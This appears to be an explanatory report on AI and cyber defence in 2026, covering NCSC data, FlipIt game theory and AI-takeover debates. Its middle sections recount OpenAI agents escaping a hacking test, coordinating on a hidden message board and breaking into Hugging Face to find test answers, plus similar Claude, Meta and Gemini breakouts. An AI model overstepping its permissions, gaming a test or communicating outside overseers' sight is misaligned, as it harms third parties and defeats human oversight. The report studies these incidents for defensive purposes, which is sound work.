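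On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organizations in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks, which were designed for red teams, let an AI system run a whole series of attack tools. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

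NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the AI frameworks gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others left the attackers with a foothold.

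In the earlier model of repeated attempts, these frameworks increase the number of attempts, *n*, but leave the chance that any one attempt succeeds, *p*, about the same. Fixing familiar weaknesses therefore gives an organization a lot of protection. The NCSC thought that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The frameworks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be quieter. Its account, like other records of break-ins, leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed.

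Even so, attackers' methods in November were far less advanced than those the Astra models used on AISI's range the same month. Sceptics had noticed a similar gap earlier in the year. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. Safeguards on commercial models probably explain part of the gap, as do the age and price of the open models that attackers can use without restriction. Attackers may also not have needed original research. State-backed groups often left their zero-days unused when an ordinary phishing email would do, and attackers with AI have little reason to look for new flaws when it can find an easier way in.

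The NCSC treated the laboratory results as a warning of what was coming. On the day AISI published them, the agency told all organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the balance of risks had changed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most advanced real attack by AI systems on public record had no human attacker behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to look for the answers to a test they were being given. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

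OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the trouble to May. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied their software, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both behaviours at about that time.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and this time investigators realized the agents had taken it over. On 5 July they shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's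 maker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had again left the test environment and reached the internet, this time by exploiting another unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. They had also started a new message board.

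Over the following days the agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and exploited them alongside flaws in the company's systems. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator control over a cluster of machines. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that Monday.

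Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The first dated from 9 July, so the agents had averaged more than two a minute. Staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

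On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, worked out that its models were probably responsible and began to contain them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the public announcement on 21 July. OpenAI, which had launched the attack unintentionally, identified the source a week after the intrusion ended.

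OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop (2026). The agents' pursuit of a good test score by unintended means was itself a fault, as were the gaps that let them act on it. According to the report, controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must not depend on one another. It adds that the protections on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and that other attackers may start using groups of cooperating agents. OpenAI promised to tighten the limits on its research network, regularly run automated attacks on its own defences, monitor the models' written reasoning and set up a central process for handling incidents.

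Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the events of May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to intervene.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies then found that their own models had done similar things. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone might have installed it. Anthropic judged that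 the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Neither Meta nor Google had set out to attack anyone. A test environment is a perimeter built to keep an attacker in, and two of the world's best-funded AI companies built ones that failed.

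### Which defences failed, and which worked

OpenAI had itself put a skilled attacker inside its network, so the premise of assume breach was literally true. Even so, the company's prevention, detection and response each worked quite differently.

Prevention failed much as Anderson's argument about Paddy and Brian predicts. OpenAI blocked the flaw it knew about, and within three days the agents were using another that it was unaware of. The agents used the same shared server to get software, communicate with each other and get out, so one weak component undermined several controls.

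Detection did better. A team saw the first signs in May, a tool raised an alert within a day in June, and another alert in July led to the discovery of a full takeover. The main weakness was in how people interpreted the alerts. In June the responders had an innocent explanation, since the agents were supposed to be hacking something. Tools that look for unusual behaviour are little help when attacking computers is normal. The message board might have revealed that something was wrong, because nothing in the test required agents in separate runs to communicate, but its significance wasn't clear at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

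The AI was also harder to evict than many human intruders, who would have been removed when OpenAI shut down the server and replaced the credentials. The prototype behind the second message board had been in training while the first board existed. If it learned then that such a board was useful, the habit was stored in the model itself, and cleaning the server would not have removed it.

Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence here for assume breach. Its outer defences and several inner barriers failed, but the company found the intruders and removed them within about two days of their first entry to its production systems, faster than the nine-day median at Mandiant's clients. The agents took thousands of actions, which gave Hugging Face plenty to notice, and a quieter intruder might have lasted longer. The agents still had time to copy private code.

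A model that fails a hard test alone may still be dangerous in a group, or against a target with easier ways in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on it. Agents running on the stronger prototype did most of the work and shared what they found on the message board.

It is less clear how much containment limited the damage. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, and that various other attacks the agents tried had failed. At Hugging Face, the agents reached only limited internal data. Barriers between systems may have helped, but the damage was also limited by what the agents were looking for. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A spy or saboteur with administrator control of the same cluster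 would have used it differently.

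## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI systems now work for both sides, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Britain's NCSC has published different views on which side gains more. In September 2026 one of its senior officials argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. But its annual report in November said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). They could both be right, because the official was writing about what AI can safely do today, while the annual report was referring to the benefits of owning the network.

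### Clear signals and costly mistakes

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins his blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that AI favors attackers because they get clearer feedback. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try many versions and keep the one that gets in. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure worked. If nobody breaks in after a company adds a firewall rule, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

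Mistakes also harm defenders more. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from trading. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. In Schwartau's inequality, waiting for that human adds to the reaction time, *R*.

How much false alarms matter depends on the action the system takes. Suppose one alert in a hundred is real, and an AI system disconnects a laptop after every alert. If each false alarm costs $200 in lost work and catching a real intruder saves $50,000, responding to 100 alerts costs about $20,000 and saves $50,000. If the system instead shuts down the company's order database, at $20,000 per false alarm, responding to 100 alerts costs about $2 million, which is a loss even if catching the intruder saves $500,000.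 Chismon's own framework allows for this, since its criteria for an automated action include its reach and how easily staff can reverse it.

His contrast is also overstated in some cases. A spy who wants to stay hidden gets no clear signal that nobody has noticed. A programmer who fixes a flaw can get fairly clear evidence of success by running the exploit again and checking that the program still works. The argument is strongest for responding to an intruder on a live network and much weaker for finding and fixing flaws in software.

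### Organizations that patch slowly

Fixing a flaw protects only those who install the fix. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that debates about AI and security mostly fit companies like Google, which can adopt a new defence quickly. They worry about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and update late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

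Many of these firms have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose a successful break-in at a small firm would earn a criminal $20,000, and an attempt has a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so nobody will spend $5,000 of an expert's time on it. But if it cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range, it would be profitable even with a 1% chance of success. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about attackers who can try thousands of targets at little extra cost. It argues that defenders should build hacking agents too, and keep them on audited cyber ranges.

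Murphy and Stone add that attackers will exploit flaws sooner, so a slow firm that catches up with today's best practice will still be too slow. Attackers were speeding up before AI agents were much use to them. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites data on 3,549 flaw-exploit pairs, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most flaws never get an exploit, so these figures describe only the minority that do.

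### The flood of repairs in 2026

The best evidence that AI helps defenders is the number of flaws that software makers are now fixing. A year ago Microsoft was fixing around 100 a month, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). In October 2026 it fixed more than in all of 2025, and *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the increase to the company's use of AI to search its own products for flaws.

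In *Patch Tuesday 2026*, the IT news site KBY Technologies counted all the flaws Microsoft published in the first 11 months of each year and how many of those Microsoft had marked as exploited.

| Period | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Exploited, 2025 | Exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July–November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 23 | 21 |

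The total number of Microsoft flaws that attackers exploited stayed flat rather than rising fivefold. For the months since July, when the flood began, the count doubled from four to eight between the two years, but chance could explain so small a difference. If each of those 12 flaws were equally likely to fall in either year, 2026 would get eight or more about one time in five.

Microsoft's count also covers only one company. Google's count for all software makers has risen this year, mostly because of flaws that already had fixes. In *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026), Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, suggests this is because AI is better at working backwards from a patch to the flaw than at finding flaws in software whose source code is secret.

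Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, called the flood of updates a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, but warned that attackers would develop attacks on the flaws as soon as the updates came out. If he is right, Microsoft has an advantage over attackers until it releases a fix, and customers who are slow to install the fix lose that advantage the same day.

Makers of open-source software have no such advantage, since anyone can read their code, but they are also fixing far more flaws than before. The Russian-language *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) summarizes figures published by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Developers fixed about 500 flaws per release until version 6.19, over 1,000 in 7.0 and over 1,500 in 7.2. Most of these flaws are old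 mistakes that are only now being found, so the rise doesn't mean that Linux has become less safe.

People still have to check and distribute the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed". Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

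Software makers could also get a head start if AI companies gave them a new model's full hacking abilities and restricted them for everyone else. The head start probably wouldn't last. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* predicts that people will share open models without these restrictions.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

A network's owner can search it for weaknesses openly, using its design plans. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to do this on a copy of their research platform. In line with assume breach, they gave the attacker an ordinary researcher's access from the start.

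For less than £150, one model found a way to reach other researchers' data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth of AI, not counting staff time.

Staff time was the larger cost. Of the three methods AISI tried, asking a model to read the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But it also took the most labour, because many of the flaws were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Letting an agent attack the copy gave fewer but more reliable results, because a working attack proves the weakness is real. Defenders therefore also benefit from Chismon's clear signal when they attack their own systems.

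AISI could fix the weakness because it found it first. An intruder with a researcher's account might have found the same route for the same £150. A basic commercial alerting system detected none of the agents' activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials.

The British government has since tried this on a larger scale. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, moved into live government networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some critical, according to Martin's account of the annual report.

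### AI defenders against AI attackers

The Zero Energy range had no security team, so it couldn't show whether an AI defender would have stopped the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI defenders on simpler networks by running the same attacker against the same machines with and without them. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to capture "flags", files planted to mark a successful break-in.

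| Defence (also Opus 4.6) | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine did little because the attacker went through a similar one next to it. The agent with control of all 30 machines stopped the attack for $1.31. But on the 30-machine network, the defenders won by setting firewalls so strictly that nobody could reach any of the servers. At a real company that would be an outage, which is the kind of mistake Chismon had in mind.

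On two ranges that were more realistic, the defender had maps, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. It saved all 16 machines on a military range, and on a company network it cut the number of machines lost by 45%. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times sooner, but it never replaced the stolen credentials and at one point locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, and several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools.

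*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which reports an earlier contest between AI agents, supports the same conclusion. Defenders successfully patched 54.3% of the time, while attackers gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time, but the difference disappeared under operational constraints. Deciding how to respond to a break-in also seems harder for AI than detecting it. In one scenario of *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents cleaning up after a break-in, most models scored 100 for detection, but their response plans mostly scored between 50 and 84.

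### When testing effort becomes very large

AI could also overturn Anderson's argument that a defender with far more resources will still miss the flaw the attacker found. Brian, the defender in Anderson's example, found only 1% of the flaws because his testing time, *T*, was a hundredth of θ, the mean time to find a given flaw. The formula for the share he finds is 1 − exp(−*T*/θ), so he would find 63% if AI raised his effective testing time to θ, and 95% if AI raised it to three times θ.

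The attacker has AI as well. Suppose the software has a million flaws, the attacker always does 1% as much testing as the defender, and the defender fixes each flaw on finding it. If they search independently, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

1,000,000 × (1 − exp(−*A*/θ)) × exp(−*T*/θ),

where *A* is the attacker's testing time.

| Defender's testing | Share the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
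|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × θ | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 1 × θ | 63% | 9,950 | 3,660 |
| 3 × θ | 95% | 29,554 | 1,471 |
| 14 × θ | almost 100% | 130,642 | 0.1 |

As both sides test more, the attacker benefits a great deal at first, but the defender later benefits even more. At 14 times θ, even an attacker who tested as much as the defender would have fewer than one usable flaw on average. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached the same general result in 2019, and Murphy and Stone explain that it depends on there being a finite number of flaws. Nobody knows which part of this table describes real software today.

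Defenders may never reach the last row, partly because programmers keep writing new code. Suppose programmers add 100,000 flaws a year and the defender tests at a rate of three times θ a year. The number of unfound flaws will settle at about 33,000, however long the testing goes on. Security fixes can introduce flaws too. Testing code before its release should help, and Google has used AI to catch a flaw in the SQLite database this way.

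The formula also treats a flaw as gone once the maker has fixed it. A company two months behind on its updates in mid-November 2026 could have had about 2,500 published Microsoft flaws open, compared with around 200 a year earlier. Few companies use all of Microsoft's products, and one Windows update installs many fixes together, so the work of updating has grown less than the number of flaws. But attackers have many more patches to reverse-engineer.

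Other weaknesses come from how an organization sets up its systems, rather than from the supplier's software. The five-step route through AISI's cloud was one of these, so no supplier could have issued a fix. Each organization has to find its own configuration mistakes, and it can make new ones whenever it changes its settings. Software testing also can't stop an accountant from believing a convincing fake invoice.

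### The short run and the long run

AI seems likely to help attackers more than defenders over the next year or two. It is exposing old flaws faster than many organizations can install the fixes, and defenders can't yet trust it to act alone on a live network. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the danger is greatest before defenders adapt. It cites the hacking tools of the 2000s, such as Metasploit, which defenders soon adopted for their own tests. But those tools needed a skilled operator, so AI agents might help attackers more than those tools did.

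Defenders could come out ahead in the long run if makers fix old flaws, check new code before release and deliver updates that install themselves. But the gains would be uneven. BCS's *Securing the age of AI* describes a growing divide between organizations that can use AI for defence and those that can't. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment may be in the second group for many years.

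The number of flaws found each month will be one sign of whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more. Schneier expects it to keep rising and then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find. Microsoft's count did fall from October to November, but one month is too short to show a trend, and the count mixes old code with new. Code that nobody has changed for years would be a better test. If AI keeps searching it with the same effort and finds fewer flaws each month, the flaws are running out.

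Break-ins will be better evidence than flaw counts of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In February 2026, NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026) reported little evidence of AI running attacks, and expected AI's effect to be faster and more competent attackers. The NCSC has since reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, mostly through familiar weaknesses. If organizations that patch within days suffer fewer break-ins while slow ones suffer more, the problem is mainly that the slow ones haven't adapted. If the fast ones suffer more too, attackers have gained an advantage that better maintenance won't remove.

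Researchers could test Chismon's argument directly by putting an AI defender on a hardened range such as Zero Energy, along with simulated staff and customers who need the network to keep working. The defender would lose points for every hour of downtime and every machine the attacker took.

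## What changes when the adversary is superhuman instead of a peer?

The AI systems that attacked networks in 2026 were better than human experts at some things and worse at others. An adversary can be superhuman in speed, by doing the same work faster, in scale, by running thousands of copies at once, or in skill, by finding methods that no human expert would. These advantages cause different problems for defenders.

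In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for AI that exceeds the best humans in both speed and strategic reasoning. Their system solved 54 hacking challenges in about 31 hours of work for $109, while human experts took 355 hours and cost $17,218. It was 774 times as fast as people at working out how a program functions without its source code. But it took 28% longer than people to exploit memory errors and twice as long on cryptography, and it was slower on the hardest challenges. They concluded that it had matched human speed but not human strategic reasoning. The lead author works for a company that sells such systems, and the results are already dated, since AI has found weaknesses in ciphers that human experts had missed.

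### The argument in premises

The case for applying assume breach to a superhuman adversary goes like this:

1. Skilled human attackers often get into well-defended organizations.
2. A more capable adversary would do at least as well against the same defences.
3. Audits, approvals and oversight bodies depend on people and software, which an adversary can deceive or break into.
4. So an institution facing a superhuman adversary should plan on a breach, including a breach of the bodies that supervise the adversary.

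The record supports premise 1 for a first foothold, and less strongly for an organization's best-protected systems.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if the more capable adversary has the same opportunities as the human attackers, because it could then copy whatever they did. A spy service can bribe an employee, send someone into the building and wait five years. An AI system confined to one data centre might be far cleverer than the spies and still have fewer options. The adversary also has to be more capable at everything the attack requires. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better at breaking in than at hiding.

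Premise 3 shows only that oversight is open to attack. An auditor who relies on an AI system's own summary of its work is easy to mislead, but checking a signed record on a separate machine makes that much harder.

The conclusion is advice, so it holds even if a breach isn't certain, as long as planning for one reduces the loss. A stronger adversary makes that planning more necessary but may also make it useless. At the pump company, containment was worth $9 million a year when the chance of a break-in was 5%. If a stronger adversary raises the chance to 50% and nothing else changes, containment is worth $90 million a year. But if the adversary is also so hard to contain that the loss with containment rises from $20 million to $195 million, compared with $200 million without it, containment is worth only $2.5 million a year.

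### What assume breach needs in order to work

Containment limits the loss if defenders can notice the intruder, act before it reaches its objective, evict it, and survive whatever it did in the meantime. The table shows the main effect of each of the adversary's advantages on these four abilities.

| Defenders must | Speed | Scale | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Bursts of activity are easier to see | More traces, but also more false leads | Fewer traces, and better imitation of staff |
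| Outpace | Less time to act | Too many intrusions for the response team | Shorter routes to the objective |
| Evict | The intruder returns sooner | More footholds to find | Footholds where nobody looks |
| Survive | Damage spreads before anyone can limit it | Many institutions fail together | Damage that nobody knows how to undo |

Greater skill helps an intruder most by making it harder to detect. If its chance of getting through each of five steps unseen rises from 80% to 98%, its chance of getting through all five unseen rises from 33% to 90%. A search that finds nothing also becomes almost worthless as evidence that no intruder is inside. If the search would find such an intruder only one time in a hundred, finding nothing lowers a 10% chance that one is inside to 9.9%.

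A detector can't spot an intruder that behaves exactly like the accountant, but the accountant never opens the pump drawings. To get them, the intruder has to do something the accountant wouldn't, or take over the account of an engineer who would. Lockheed's alarms caught an intruder this way in 2011. The best place for a sensor against a very skilled intruder is probably right beside whatever the intruder wants.

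Speed does the most harm when defenders try to outpace the intruder, but it can't shorten every delay. The spies took 60 days to reach the pump company's drawings. Suppose 40 of those days were their own work and 20 were waiting, for example for a technician to log in. An attacker *k* times as fast would need

20 + 40/*k* days.

An attacker working at 11 times human speed would need about 24 days, and one working at 1,000 times human speed would still need just over 20. Defenders who take 30 days to detect and remove an intruder would stop the human spies but neither of the faster attackers. Defenders who take 15 days would stop all three.

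A delay that no amount of thinking can shorten is more useful against a fast adversary than a puzzle, which it could solve quickly. Examples include a slow link out of the network and a rule that large transfers wait until the next morning. A cleverer attacker might still find a way around these delays.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect incident response and patching to become bottlenecks because organizations designed both around human timescales. Defenders can automate the fastest parts, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

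An adversary that runs many intrusions at once can overwhelm a response team that would beat any single intruder. Suppose the team can work on five intrusions at once and each takes two days, so it clears 2.5 a day. If the adversary starts ten a day, the backlog will reach 225 after a month. Scale also makes eviction harder. If the adversary has 100 footholds, investigators need about a 99.95% chance of finding each one to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

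### A game of repeated takeovers

If eviction never lasts, the defender has to keep repeating it. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) worked out in *FlipIt* how often that is worth doing. They thought designers should expect "repeated total compromise", including the theft of secret keys. Three of the four worked for RSA, which had lost its SecurID seeds to spies in 2011.

In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Each player has a button, and every press gives that player control at a cost. For the attacker, a press means breaking in again, and for the defender it means rebuilding the server or changing the password. Neither player sees the other's presses, and they can find out who has control only by pressing. A player's net gain is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing.

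In the simplest version, both players press at regular intervals, starting at a random moment. Suppose the attacker moves every *a* days and the defender every *d* days, with the attacker moving at least as often. After each clean-up, the attacker's next move comes on average *a*/2 days later, so the defender has control for *a*/(2*d*) of the time. Let *c* be the cost of a clean-up and *b* the cost of a break-in, both measured in days of control. The net gains are

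defender: *a*/(2*d*) − *c*/*d*

attacker: 1 − *a*/(2*d*) − *b*/*a*.

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own interval alone. When break-ins cost no more than clean-ups, the equilibrium intervals are *a* = 2*c* and *d* = 2*c*²/*b*, and the attacker has control for a fraction 1 − *b*/(2*c*) of the time. The table shows the results if a clean-up costs the defender the equivalent of ten days of control.

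| Cost of a break-in | Attacker moves every | Defender moves every | Attacker in control | Attacker's net gain | Defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 20 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 20 days | 200 days | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.1 days | 20 days | 2,000 days | 99.5% | 99% | 0 |

The attacker that can break in with less effort gains control because the defender stops cleaning up, not because it attacks more often. When the attacker returns every 20 days, each clean-up gives the defender an average of ten days of control but takes effort worth the same ten days. The defender therefore does equally well whether it cleans up every 200 days or never.

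The defender's net gain is zero in every row, because when costs are equal it spends as much on clean-ups as its half of the time in control is worth. By this measure, cheaper attacks don't harm the defender. The measure leaves out the harm to people such as a hospital's patients, who care who controls its computers but don't pay for the clean-ups.

Each player's costs are measured relative to what control is worth to that player. An attacker that badly wants a particular server will behave like one whose break-ins are very cheap, even if it spends a lot of money.

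FlipIt assumes that every move succeeds and gives complete control, so it has no failed break-ins or internal barriers. It also assumes that costs never change and that the harm stops as soon as the defender regains control, whereas a real attacker keeps the drawings it has stolen. *FlipThem* (2014) extends the game to several resources, which can help the defender. An attacker that needs three systems at once and controls each one 95% of the time, independently, has all three only 86% of the time.

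A more skilled attacker might also learn when the defender last cleaned up the system, for instance by changing a password. The attacker can detect the change just by trying to log in. The defender doesn't learn from changing the password whether anyone had stolen it. If the defender cleans up on a regular schedule, such an attacker can strike just after each clean-up and stay in control nearly all the time.

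Van Dijk and colleagues proved that a defender can remove this advantage by cleaning up at random times, so that the chance of a clean-up in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. The attacker then does best by moving at regular intervals and ignoring what it has learned. Intelligence doesn't help predict a truly random event, so this defence should also hold against a superhuman attacker, as long as the attacker can't see or influence the random choice.

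The defender can also drive the attacker out by cleaning up its systems so often that break-ins aren't worthwhile. If the attacker needs a day of control to justify a break-in, the defender has to clean up more often than every two days. If the attacker needs only a tenth of a day, the defender has to clean up more often than about every five hours, and those five hours of control must be worth more than the effort of each clean-up. No team of people could rebuild a company's servers by hand at that rate. Software can automatically replace a virtual machine with a clean copy. Van Dijk and colleagues saw great potential in this, but it fails if the intruder has compromised the clean copy.

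### Losses that nobody can learn from

The game in FlipIt never ends, so a defender who loses control can always win it back, but some losses outside the model are permanent. An institution with a 10% chance of a breach each year should expect about two in 20 years, and it can use the first to prepare for the second. If the first breach would destroy it, its chance of lasting 20 years is 12%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would cause a loss of this kind for all of humanity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes their comparison of AI safety with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. The designers of a space probe can't repair it after launch. A nuclear reaction can escalate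 faster than its operators can respond. A computer's defences have to hold against every strange case that an intelligent opponent might exploit. With a superhuman AI, that opponent could be the system that engineers are trying to make safe. Yudkowsky had already compared AI safety with computer security in *AI safety mindset* (2017).

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on the difference between two periods. In the first, called Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, called After, it could succeed if it tried. Engineers can run safe tests only Before, but the results have to hold After. An excerpt from the book's online supplement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to testing a colleague as pretend dictator of a town before giving him the whole country.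 He may behave well in the town only because the residents can still throw him out.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion replied that there won't be one test followed by one real deployment. Companies will give each new generation of AI a little more responsibility, and systems that still make mistakes at everything else are unlikely to be perfect at hiding bad intentions. People should therefore see increasingly large failures long before one that kills everyone. If disaster came anyway, the researcher wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

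Another commenter answered that this doesn't close the gap. Engineers can improve their monitoring after every failure they see, but they can't test it against an AI that could take over until such an AI exists, and they can't repeat that test if the monitoring fails.

The events of 2026 fit the alignment researcher's prediction quite well. AI agents broke out of their test environments several times, people noticed, and nobody died. But a visible failure helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the tests continue, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. These incidents also can't show how an AI would behave if it could win, because none of these agents could have won.

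Kraus accepts that the danger may be real but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't prove it. Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could make an AI takeover harder at each obstacle in the book's story. Cheap AI models could read a stronger model's messages and memories for signs of scheming, and other AI systems might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't know how to keep those systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent this.

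Kraus also finds it implausible that the AI in the story could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, while its makers did no real safety testing. By late 2026, governments and companies were testing models and publishing alarming results, which is closer to what Kraus expected than to the story.

For security planning, the argument matters even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. When a loss is irreversible, *l* equals *L*, and detecting it afterward has no value. The money should go into preventing the loss or ensuring that no single system can cause it. Assume breach is still useful earlier, for catching the intruder while the irreversible step is several barriers away.

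### The Mossad joke

An unbeatable attacker can also be a reason to stop worrying. Mickens (2014), in *This World of Ours*, joked that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password and some caution with strange emails are probably enough against everyone else. Against the Mossad, he suggested magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and he expected those to fail too.

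Mickens was making a serious point about threat models, which describe who might attack a system and what they can do. He complained that researchers were studying how to attack pacemakers with a crisp tin while ordinary people still had no easy way to make strong, memorable passwords. It is a waste of effort to build a defence that makes no difference against the Mossad and that nobody needs against anyone else.

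The joke exaggerates how little defenders can do. State attackers have budgets, so blocking their cheap methods raises their costs. Lockheed's analysts also stopped attackers who had a zero-day exploit.

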